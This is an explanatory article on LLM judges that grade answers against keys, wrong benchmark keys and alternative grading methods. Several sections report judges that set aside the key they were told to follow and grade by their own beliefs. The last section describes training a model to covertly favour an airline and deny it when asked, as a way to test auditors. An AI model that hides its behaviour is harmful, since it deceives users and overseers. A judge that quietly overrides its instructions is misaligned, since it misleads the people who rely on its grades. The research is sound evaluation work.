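The answer key improved eleven of the twelve judges that the researchers tested with and without it, by 6 to 19 points. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, did worse than guessing in both conditions, so it apparently couldn't do the comparison. Qwen3 1.7B with the key did slightly better than Qwen3 235B without it. Krumdick and colleagues found the same kind of gain when they gave judges human-written references for business and finance questions.

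But the table also shows that the near-perfect agreement on MATH doesn't extend to every kind of answer. Qwen3 1.7B reached a pi of 0.97 on MATH, whereas 81% accuracy on a balanced set corresponds to a pi of 0.62 at most. VerifyBench includes answers that are harder to compare, such as equations, lists of values and phrases. Math-verify, the program that supplied the true grades for MATH, was right on only 86% of the numerical answers in VerifyBench and 76% of the expressions. It may do better on MATH, where the answers have a more regular format, but some of the remaining disagreements on MATH could be the program's errors.

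On the hard set, a judge that rejected every answer would score 70.9%. Many of the judges scored lower, and GPT-4o scored only slightly higher, at 72.6%. However, the selection of answers for this set put five judges at a disadvantage, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. At most three of the five could be right about any answer in the set, so their average accuracy could hardly exceed 60%.

The results of judges that took no part in the selection are more informative. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B, which was trained specifically for this kind of grading, scored highest, both at 87.9%. (These scores come from the paper's results table; its text still gives 72.4% as the highest.) A version of CompassVerifier with only 3 billion parameters scored 84.6%, well above GPT-4o, so specialized training can make up for small size. Even with the key, the best judges misgraded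 about one in eight of these disputed answers.

Judges had the most trouble with certain kinds of answer. On the ordinary set, GPT-4o correctly graded 95% of numerical answers, but only 87% of answers with several numbers and 78% of equations. Judges often rejected the right numbers because they were in a different order, or a correct expression because it wasn't simplified. These are false rejects, whereas judges without a key usually err by accepting wrong answers. Judges with a key still accepted some wrong answers, and Yan and colleagues attribute the large share of wrong answers in the hard set to larger models' tendency to accept them.

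The quality of the judge also affected training. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics problems several times, with a different judge providing the reward in each run. Judges that did well on VerifyBench produced larger gains on other mathematics tests, and weak judges could make the model worse.

VerifierBench, another 2025 benchmark for judges that compare answers with a key, resembles Yan and colleagues' ordinary set but draws on 14 sources instead of 41. They also classify answers more finely than VerifierBench does, add the hard set and include answers from reasoning models.

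### Why is matching usually easier?

When a question has only one correct answer, a judge without a key can grade by solving the question and checking whether the candidate's answer matches its solution. Chandak and colleagues use this to show formally that anyone who can solve and match can also verify. A key gives the judge the solution, so it only has to match, which usually takes far less knowledge than solving.

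Some comparisons are still difficult. One task in VerifyBench's hard set was to sort 19 words alphabetically. The candidate's list was in the right order but left out "cortex" and "foot", and the judges disagreed about it. Finding the missing words takes no special knowledge, but the judge has to check both lists carefully.

Other comparisons require mathematics. In one case, the key gave a lower limit of (1 + √5)/2 and the candidate gave √((3 + √5)/2). These are equal, because squaring the first gives (6 + 2√5)/4, which is (3 + √5)/2. One of OpenAI's gpt-oss models derived this and accepted the answer. Yan and colleagues count this as a judge error because the human label was "false", but the label appears to be wrong.

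### The matching rule has to be written down

People who agree about the facts can still disagree about whether an answer matches the key. Suppose the question is "How long is the main span of the Golden Gate Bridge?" and the key is "1,280 m". The table shows how a judge following each of three published prompts would grade five possible answers. Chandak and colleagues allow numbers to differ by less than 1%. Yan and colleagues tell the judge to ignore "irrelevant details such as units, symbols, whether or not to approximate". For SimpleQA, the table assumes that the final zero in the key isn't a significant figure, as in the prompt's example of 120k.

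| Answer | SimpleQA | Chandak and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1.28 km" | Correct | Match | Match |
| "1,270 m" | Incorrect | Match (0.8% off) | Unclear |
| "Around 1,300 m" | Not attempted | No match (1.6% off) | Unclear |
| "1,280 feet" | Incorrect | No match | Match, if the judge ignores the unit |
| "1,280 m, and it opened in 1936" | Unclear | Match | Match |

Only the first answer clearly gets the same grade under all three rules. None of them is right for every purpose. An engineer might reject 1,270 m, while 1,300 m could be close enough for a travel guide. But if nobody writes the rule down, each judge will apply its own, and two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

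A rule can also fail on questions it wasn't written for. Read literally, a 1% tolerance would accept any year from 2002 to 2042 when the key is 2022. A sensible judge would probably treat a year as a date, not a quantity, but the prompt doesn't require this. A literal reading would matter for SimpleQA, where Wei and colleagues found that about a third of the answers are dates.

Ignoring units is safe when the question specifies the unit and the candidate leaves it out, but not when the candidate gives a different one, since 1,280 feet is only about 390 metres. A better instruction would be to accept a missing unit if the question specifies it, and to convert any other unit before comparing.

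The last answer in the table adds a false claim about when the bridge opened, which was in 1937. SimpleQA's definition of a correct answer only rules out contradictions of the key, and the key doesn't include the year. But the prompt also requires hedged answers to contain no incorrect information. To apply that requirement here, the judge would have to supply the year itself, so it would be grading part of the answer without a key. If the candidate had written 1937, all three rules would accept the answer, but a judge that had the year as 1936 might reject it. The simplest solution is to grade only what the question asks for, but then a correct grade doesn't mean the rest of the answer is true.

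Answers more specific than the key raise the same difficulty. Chandak and colleagues accept "Labrador" when the key is "dog", because a Labrador is a dog. If the animal was a poodle, the answer is wrong, but the judge can't tell that from the key.

Their prompt also allows a response to include "additional possible correct answers" as long as it covers the key. A judge could therefore accept "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst", which SimpleQA counts as incorrect. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test candidates that give several answers to raise the chance that one matches.

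The human labels in VerifyBench also depend on unwritten rules. One problem asks for the difference between five apples picked and six left on the tree. The key is 1, and the candidate answered −1. In another, the key is that a lion called Lily is yellow. The candidate wrote that she might be yellow, since the other lions were, but that the text didn't state it. In both cases, the judge rejected the answer and the human labelers accepted it. Neither judgment is absurd, and the prompt has no rule about signs or hedging, so some of what the benchmark counts as the judge's errors may be reasonable readings of incomplete instructions.

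A score from grading against a key should come with the judge's prompt and settings. SimpleQA Verified, a later set of 1,000 questions based on SimpleQA, keeps the three grades but has a new grading prompt from Google. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* uses that prompt but reports the share of correct answers, whereas Google combines this share with accuracy on attempted questions. Even with the same prompt, a judge can grade a borderline answer differently from run to run. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA*, a public implementation that follows the official one, runs GPT-4o as the judge at a temperature of 0.5, which leaves some randomness in its output. Chandak and colleagues set their judges' temperature to zero to reduce this variation.

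## Does the judge follow the key when it believes something else?

An answer key only helps if the judge grades against it. When the key differs from what the judge learned in training, the judge may grade by its own "belief", meaning the answer it gives or accepts when it has no key. For example, a judge that learned that van Dijk scored could accept "Virgil van Dijk" even though the key lists "Wout Weghorst".

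*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct keys with wrong ones. One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup. The original key is Gianluigi Buffon, and one of the swapped keys is Jens Lehmann. GPT-4o wrote one answer to fit each key. Pairing each answer with each key gives four combinations for which the correct grade is known.

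| | Answer names Buffon | Answer names Lehmann |
|---|---|---|
| Original key: Buffon | Correct | Incorrect |
| Swapped key: Lehmann | Incorrect | Correct |

The judges received the SimpleQA prompt, which tells them to grade against the key, so the truth about the award shouldn't affect the grade. Lee and colleagues chose the wrong keys in several ways:

- A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the same dataset. Buffon became Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer.
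- A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as Lehmann. The researchers kept only those that none of the judges thought were true.
- An own-belief swap uses the judge's own answer, on questions where that answer disagreed with the original key.

The questions were 1,000 each from NQ-Open, PopQA and the science dataset SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. The thirteen judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models.

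### Rejecting an answer that matches

The table shows results for random swaps on SciQ. The first two columns give the share of answers graded correctly with each key. The last two split the swapped-key results by answer, and a judge that followed the key would score 100% in both.

| Judge | Original key | Swapped key | Rejects the true answer | Accepts the answer that matches the swapped key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
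| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 4B with reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |

(The last two columns should average to the swapped-key score. For Qwen3 30B with reasoning they come to 84.5%, a small discrepancy in the published tables.)

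GPT-4o's 49.8% came from rejecting most answers, not from guessing. It rejected most of the true answers, which didn't match the swapped key, and 86% of the answers that did match. It graded as if an answer had to both match the key and be true, which is impossible when the key is false.

Llama 3.3 70B graded by the facts more often. It accepted 58% of the true answers even though they contradicted the key, and rejected 70% of the answers that matched it. A judge that ignored the key completely would score 0% with swapped keys, so a score below 50% is a sign that the judge is using its own knowledge.

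Across the datasets, judges most often failed by rejecting an answer that matched the swapped key. GPT-5 and the Qwen models trained to reason at length before answering rarely did this. When they failed, they usually accepted the true answer even though it didn't match the key.

Reasoning raised the larger Qwen3 model's swapped-key score from 49.3% to 85.2%, but raised the 4-billion-parameter version's score only from 54.7% to 58.3%. Size alone didn't help, since the drop on SciQ among the Qwen2.5 models grew from 42 points with 7 billion parameters to 49 with 32 billion and 58 with 72 billion.

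### When judges depart from the key

Judges followed a wrong key more often when it was believable. With plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o graded 77.1% of answers correctly and Llama 3.3 70B graded 78.8% correctly, far more than with random swaps. This may explain why the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study mostly followed faulty references, whose errors were probably less obvious than random swaps.

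Lee and colleagues replaced some names with those of very famous people, such as Elizabeth II, and others with those of obscure people, such as Izumi Iimura. Judges departed from the key more often when the name was famous, perhaps because they had enough information about Elizabeth II to rule her out. They also departed from it more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly.

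With the own-belief swap, the gap between the original and swapped keys almost disappeared on NQ-Open. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges can follow the instructions, and that they fail because the key conflicts with what they believe.

The result also suggests that disagreeing with the key isn't enough to cause the failure. The judges did about equally well with both keys in this test, even though only the original key contradicted their own answers. Some of those answers may have been weak guesses that the judges gave up easily once they saw the key. Others may hardly have conflicted with it. For a word meaning the separation of church and state, for instance, the key was "separationism" and GPT-4o had answered "secularism".

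This is reassuring because when the judge and the key disagree in a real benchmark, usually the key is right and the judge is wrong. It also fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges given a human-written reference could grade questions they had answered incorrectly themselves.

### Can the prompt make the judge follow the key?

Some prompts tell the judge to set its own knowledge aside. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) says "Do not rely on external knowledge." The one in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) calls the key authoritative and forbids the judge to question or change it.

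Lee and colleagues tried a similar instruction on GPT-4o, along with three other changes. The table shows how many percentage points GPT-4o's accuracy fell when the key was swapped.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Told to use only the key | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
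| Writes out its reasoning first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned grades | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The strict instruction cut the drop by about a third for random swaps but barely changed it for plausible ones. Worked examples did little or made things worse. Writing out the reasoning reduced the drop for plausible swaps on all four datasets, but increased it for random swaps on every dataset except PopQA.

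To find out why, the researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right grade into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge instead of the key. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped key was "Bing Russell". The answer matched the key, but GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, so it graded the answer "incorrect". Reasoning gave GPT-4o more opportunity to notice that the key was false, and it then marked the candidate wrong for the key's error.

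These tests used only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so they don't show whether a strict instruction would remove the few failures that remain in a judge like GPT-5.

### Newer judges

Later studies have tested newer models on related conflicts, though not with the same swaps. In Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues' *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro marked answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. The judges marked with no solution, the official solution or a false one. The official solution moved their marks closer to the human marks, and the false one moved them further away.

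Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the judges defer to the solution they receive. But judges given false solutions still ranked the answers in much the same order as people did. If they had followed those solutions completely, correct answers would have lost marks and the ranking would probably no longer have matched the human one. The judges seem to have combined the solution with their own knowledge of physics.

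*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) found that judges can also follow a faulty reference too readily. The judges checked answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. They could see the titles, dates and abstracts of both the older and newer standards. In some runs, they also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

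| Judge | Documents only | With the faulty record | With the record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The record creates the same kind of conflict as an answer key, and these judges mostly followed the record. Listing a replaced standard as "in force" is a believable error, like a plausible swap. The warning restored most of the catches for three judges, but it also brought back false alarms about standards still in force.

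How a prompt ranks two sources also affects models that answer questions. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models news passages containing a planted false answer. For events before its training cutoff, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time when told to resolve conflicts with the answer it believed correct. The rate rose to 74.8% when it was told to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from the passage or abstain. Asking for a check didn't protect GPT-5.1, apparently because the same prompt gave the passage priority.

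Newer models still have trouble following text that is obviously false. In Sun, Bai and Dredze's *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2 had to answer from a passage alone. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage made implausible claims that contradicted its knowledge than when the passage matched that knowledge. Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models may therefore be more biased judges. But they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and GPT-5's results in the swapped-key study suggest the opposite.

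### What this means for ordinary benchmarks

A swapped-key score applies only to questions with false keys, and most keys in a real benchmark are true. If 2% of the keys were false, a judge that ignored every false key would misapply the key on at most 2% of the questions for that reason.

Judges usually grade well when the key is correct. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge 500 pairs of answers to questions with one correct answer each. Its balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the key and 0.645 with neither the key nor any source material. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a check of 30 grades from Gemini 2.5 Flash that found one error, in which the judge overruled the key. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" and the key concerned the cast of the 2003 film. The candidate had explained that the boy and girl characters have no names. The judge accepted this answer, which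 is reasonable given how badly the question was worded.

The risk is greater for three kinds of question. The first is questions whose answers changed after the judge was trained. If the key names the winner of a recent election, the judge may reject it in favour of the previous office holder. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that judges defer to the key more on facts that change often, so the risk may be highest for facts that were stable for years and then changed.

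Disputed facts also test whether the judge follows the key. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 50 answers from a test based on contradictory Wikipedia passages. Its average kappa with the human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 among the human graders. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that beliefs also affect how models judge persuasion, essays and debates, where there is usually no key to limit the effect.

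The risk is greatest when a task is deliberately counterfactual, because then many or all of the keys contradict the judge's beliefs. Such tasks test whether a candidate can answer from a text it would otherwise reject. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommends treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. The question is whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the key is "Yes". The candidate said that most causes could be treated at home and repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o marked this incorrect because the advice was dangerous. The advice is dangerous, but the task was to answer from the passage. A judge that grades this way penalizes candidates for following their instructions, and could rank a candidate that ignored the passage above one that used it.

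### Should a judge overrule a wrong key?

Lee and colleagues count every departure from the key as an error, but a judge that overrules a wrong key may be giving the answer the right grade. Yeadon and colleagues instead count following a wrong key as an error, because they compare the judge's marks with human marks based on the correct solution. Incomplete keys are also a practical reason to let a judge question the key. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that graded 624 answers against references alone made 5 errors that were too lenient and 66 that were too strict, mostly because the references were incomplete.

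However, a judge that overrules the key often still gives the wrong grade. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o rejected most of the true answers along with the false ones, so a candidate that answered correctly would usually get no credit, even when the judge also had the right answer.

Even a judge that overrules keys more consistently can make the score unreliable if it doesn't report which keys it overruled. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the judge disagrees with the key on 50 of them. The key is wrong on 20 of those, and the judge is wrong on the other 30. If the judge grades all 50 by its own beliefs, it may correct some grades on the 20 and make some wrong on the 30, where its own mistakes decide the grades as they would without a key. The score doesn't show which grades changed, so nobody can undo the bad changes or fix the wrong keys. A different judge would overrule different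 keys, so the two judges' scores would no longer be comparable.

To avoid this, the judge can grade strictly against the key and separately flag any key that looks wrong, with a reason. The grades still measure agreement with the key, and a person can check the 50 flagged keys, correct the 20 wrong ones and have every candidate's answers to those 20 questions regraded. The 30 mistaken flags take some time to check but don't change any grades.

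The prompt in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* has no such flag. It lets the judge return "undetermined" only when the response has no single final answer.

A judge that can flag a conflict won't always do so. Shah and colleagues gave judges an option to report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, Gemma 4 for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude Opus 4.5 for none. The judges almost never used it on correct answers, so a flag was informative, though its absence meant little.

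The extra option may also affect the judge's other findings. With it, Claude caught 13 of the outdated citations instead of 9, and GPT-5.5 caught 7 instead of 9, although differences this small could be chance. A cautious design would check each key once, in a separate request that doesn't include any candidate's answer. The judge would be doing that check without a key, so it could only find errors it knows enough to recognize.

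## What if the key is wrong, incomplete or impossible to write?

Grading against a key makes whoever wrote the key, rather than the judge, responsible for knowing the right answer. If the person who wrote the World Cup question had entered "Memphis Depay", a judge that followed the key would reject the correct answer, "Wout Weghorst", every time, however capable it was. Letting the judge overrule keys it thinks are wrong doesn't solve this, because it will also overrule some that are right.

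### How often are keys wrong?

Wrong keys are common on hard questions. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right final answer through faulty reasoning. For the team's own business questions, experts spent about an hour writing and verifying each question and its answer.

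Answer keys written by experts can be wrong too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote and reviewed for the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time and estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the June 2026 revision, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, leaving 338. Some corrections may have changed the question and not the answer, so the share of wrong keys could be lower than 42%. The first estimate was probably too low because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and a reviewer who doesn't solve it can easily miss an error.

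Estimates of how many answers in the Humanity's Last Exam key are wrong depend on who checks and how. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research. The audit found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that were misleading or contradicted the published literature. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. In a later check for the paper *Humanity's Last Exam*, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a biology, chemistry and health subset, and with 15.4% in the whole public set. Counting an answer as disputed when even one expert disagrees raises the 18% to 25%, closer to FutureHouse's figure.

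Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions of the exam. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Many of the keys were wrong, though not all of the revised ones, since some revisions only changed the explanation that comes with the answer, which plays no part in grading. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts the next words and another accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. In theory, the rate is exactly 1, but the key was "less than 1", because different hardware routines give slightly different numbers.

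A key can also be a program. For a coding task, it is usually a set of tests that accept any program with the right outputs. For a task that turns a plain-language question into a database query, it is a reference query, and the candidate's query passes if it returns the same result. These keys don't need a judge model, but they can still be wrong. A test may require a detail the task didn't mention and reject a correct program, or it may omit a case and accept a faulty one. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), the researchers suspected defects in 73 reference queries from a set of 508 questions. Human auditors who didn't know which queries were suspected found defects in 40 of the 73. The researchers estimate that 17.5% of all the reference queries are defective, though they hadn't planned that calculation in advance.

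### What do wrong keys do to a score?

Suppose a share w of the keys is wrong and the judge follows every key exactly. A candidate with true accuracy a gets credit for a correct answer only if the key is also correct. Where the key is wrong, the candidate gets credit only if it makes the same mistake. Let c be the probability that a wrong answer to one of these questions matches the wrong key. If wrong keys are equally common among easy and hard questions,

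reported accuracy = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × w × c.

A perfect candidate scores 1 − w, which is 90% if 10% of the keys are wrong. The table shows how other candidates score with the same keys if their mistakes never match the mistakes in the keys, so c is 0.

| True accuracy | Reported accuracy | Answers marked wrong, out of 100 | Correct answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 64 | 4 (6%) |
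| 80% | 72% | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| 95% | 85.5% | 14.5 | 9.5 (66%) |
| 100% | 90% | 10 | 10 (100%) |

Wrong keys hardly matter when the candidate is weak, because nearly all the answers marked wrong really are wrong. But when a candidate is right 95% of the time, two-thirds of its apparent errors are errors in the key, so someone who reads through them to learn what the model can't do will mostly find faults in the benchmark. Scores also stop rising at about 90%, which can look like a limit on what models can do.

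Errors in physics benchmarks have lowered models' scores. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts examined 152 apparent model errors on three benchmarks drawn from public sources, and attributed 148 to the benchmark or the grader and only 4 to the model. The researchers also found mostly benchmark errors on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on those questions rose from 47% to 79%, and Claude Fable 5's from 47% to 76%.

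Wrong keys are especially likely in hard benchmarks if their makers keep only the questions that current models fail. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and a model can answer 80% of all the questions. It fails 190 of the 950 questions with correct keys. It also appears to fail nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, because its right answers don't match. The benchmark then has about 240 questions, and 21% of them have wrong keys, although only 5% of the submissions did. (These numbers are invented.)

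Corrections change scores more than rankings. When Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on their revised version of the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained between 8 and 12 points, and their order stayed the same except that a tie disappeared. On the questions with a revised problem or answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. FrontierMath scores also rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements. This makes sense, because when a key is wrong, every candidate that answers correctly usually loses the same point. Close rankings are less secure, since a candidate trained on the keys can gain points by repeating their mistakes.

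A very high score also limits how many keys can be wrong. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95.45%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which is 189 of the 198 questions. At most 9 keys are wrong, unless the model gave the same wrong answer as the key on some questions. That could realistically happen on a multiple-choice test, which has few wrong answers to choose from, some more tempting than others.

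### How can someone find the wrong keys?

Checking every key by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often use models' answers to choose which questions to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed the exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key, and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam. The other questions it reviewed were difficult, depended on an image or referred to other questions.

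Agreement among models doesn't prove that a key is wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspicious GPQA-Diamond questions. One had independent support for a different answer, one was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the pattern of right and wrong answers across models to look for bad keys, and flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA-Diamond questions it analysed. On these, weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones agreed on a plausible option that the key marks wrong. A wrong key would produce that pattern, but so would a convincing wrong option, and GPQA's wrong options were designed to attract people without expert knowledge. The study treated the GPQA keys as correct, so its results don't show which explanation applies.

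A model can also audit the keys directly. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 medical exam questions without seeing the twelve tested models' answers. It chose its own answer, then rated the key as correct, correct but with an equally good alternative, ambiguous, wrong or outdated. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised every model's score by two to three points and hardly changed their order. Among 94 questions that no model had "solved" and on which at least eight agreed on another answer, the auditor flagged 59, and in 45 cases it chose the same answer as those models. The keys could be wrong, or the auditor and the models could share a mistake. The researchers released the flagged questions so that clinicians could decide.

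An audit that checks only the keys models disagree with can raise scores but never lower them, because it misses wrong answers that match a wrong key. To look for such cases, the medical audit also included 60 randomly chosen questions that all twelve models had answered "correctly". A sound audit needs such a sample and someone who can settle disputes without relying on another model's opinion.

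### When the key is incomplete or out of date

A key that was correct when written can still cause errors if it goes out of date or leaves out other correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* gives the example of "What is the largest city in Ohio?" The key lists several spellings of Cleveland, but Columbus is now larger, so a judge that follows the key rejects the right answer. For another question, about where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, the key is "Moonee Ponds", a suburb of Melbourne, and the judge rejects "Melbourne".

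The researchers audited the keys for 52 questions from three popular datasets and found 38 acceptable and 11 partly wrong, with 3 unresolved. They also had people fact-check 400 answers from a larger dataset, which labels answers correct or incorrect by whether they agree with the key. They estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers labelled incorrect were actually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. A match with the key was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

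Their remedy, FactForm, uses this asymmetry. A model reads only the question and writes up to three Wikipedia searches. A second request turns the passages into a short note of facts, or reports that they don't settle the question. The judge then receives the question, the key, the note and the answer, and fills in a form:

- If the answer matches the key, it gets full credit, whatever the note contains.
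- If it differs from the key, the judge checks it against the note, which supports the answer, contradicts it or doesn't settle the matter.
- Only if the note doesn't settle it does the judge use its own knowledge, and then the answer gets at most three-quarters of the credit.

A program turns the form into a score between 0 and 1, with deductions for false statements about what the question asks. The searches never include the answer, so a wrong answer can't steer them towards passages that seem to support it. A search for "Cleveland largest city Ohio", for example, might well find an old page that agrees. The same note also works for every candidate's answer to a question.

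On new answers, FactForm took an average of 0.08 points off correct answers, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for three ordinary judges that saw only the key. It gave wrong answers an average of 0.07 points, about the same as two of the ordinary judges but more than the third's 0.03. Just adding the note to the ordinary judges' prompts achieved about half of FactForm's improvement over the best of them. The results were weaker with another judge model, GPT-6.1 Terra: on the answers that all the methods scored, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the ordinary judges.

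FactForm can also make grading worse when the key is already good. For example, one question asks which number on the Beaufort scale means a gale, and the key is 8. In the note, a gale spans forces 8 and 9, so the judge accepted "9". Among answers the dataset labelled correct, a simple right-or-wrong judge with the key made fewer errors than FactForm. The researchers conclude that matching is hard to beat when the key is complete and current.

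The note is a second key, which a model has written from Wikipedia, so the grade now depends on whether the note is correct. Wikipedia also describes the world at the time of the search, while a question may refer to an earlier time. Where possible, it is safer to write questions whose answers won't change, such as "Which city in Ohio had the most people in the 2020 census?" Chandak and colleagues point out that SimpleQA and BrowseComp asked their question writers to do this.

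### When there is no single answer to match

Many multiple-choice questions have a single correct answer only when their options are shown. "Which of these is a mammal?" has one correct answer if the options are a trout, a frog, a bat and a hen. Without the options, the question becomes "Name a mammal", and a grader using a key that contains only "bat" would reject thousands of correct answers. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions to get ones that made sense on their own and had a single correct answer.

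Other tasks have no short answer to put in a key. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying known primes and adding 1, while Euler used a sum that grows without limit. Both proofs are valid, but they don't match. Two good translations of a sentence can differ in nearly every word, and one can be better than the other without either being wrong. A long report may include most of the facts in a reference report, leave out a few and add others that are true. If the judge grades only whether the two reports match, it gives one grade to many separate claims.

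Checking a property directly can also be easier than comparing an answer with a key, as with the graph that must contain a cycle. If the task is to write a school timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once, a program can look for clashes in seconds. A reference timetable wouldn't help, because a good timetable could differ from it in every slot.

Chandak and colleagues suggest lists of answers, rubrics and running the candidate's program for some of these cases. Formal proof checking is another option for mathematics, though each of these methods has a weakness.

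| Method | What it checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| List of accepted answers | Does the answer match any item on the list? | The list omits a correct answer or becomes outdated |
| Expert rubric | Does the answer meet each criterion? | The criteria miss something important, or the judge can't tell whether the answer meets them |
| Execution | Does the program produce the right results? | The tests miss a fault or demand an unstated detail |
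| Formal proof checking | Does every step follow from fixed rules? | The formal statement differs from the original problem |

When a question has only a few correct answers, such as the members of a small committee, the easiest solution is to list them in the key. A list doesn't help with "Name a mammal", where the judge needs a rule instead.

A rubric suits long answers because it divides them into smaller claims, but it helps the judge more when its criteria contain the facts. If a criterion is "Gives the 2023 expense as $7,875", the judge only has to find a matching figure in the answer, whereas with "Gives accurate figures" it has to rely on its own knowledge. Writing the facts in takes more expert time but keeps most of the advantage of a key. The rubric should also have a rule for false claims that no criterion mentions, since an answer could otherwise meet every criterion and still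 mislead the reader.

Execution accepts solutions the test writer never thought of, which is its main advantage over matching. But the tests cover only the inputs someone chose, so a faulty program can pass all of them.

A formal proof checker is the strictest of the four. The candidate writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks each step against the rules of logic, so persuasive wording has no effect. The checker can't establish whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If someone writes a statement that accidentally assumes a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion about that number follows, because no such number exists. The proof is then valid but worthless, and a person who understands the problem has to notice the mistake.

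### Making the key first

Researchers can avoid some errors in the key by inventing the facts they ask about. In the study that trained models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, every answer in the key was certain to be right, and no model could have known it from earlier training. Similarly, a program that writes arithmetic problems can calculate the answers, which will be right if the program is correct.

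The same approach can test methods for auditing language models, which are usually hard to test because nobody knows what a complete audit should find. Suppose researchers train a model to recommend one airline whenever a user mentions travel, and to deny doing so when asked. An auditor, either a person or another model, questions the trained model without knowing what the researchers did and writes a report. The judge compares the report with a description of the planted behaviour and decides whether the report identifies it. The description serves as the key, so the judge doesn't need to examine the trained model.

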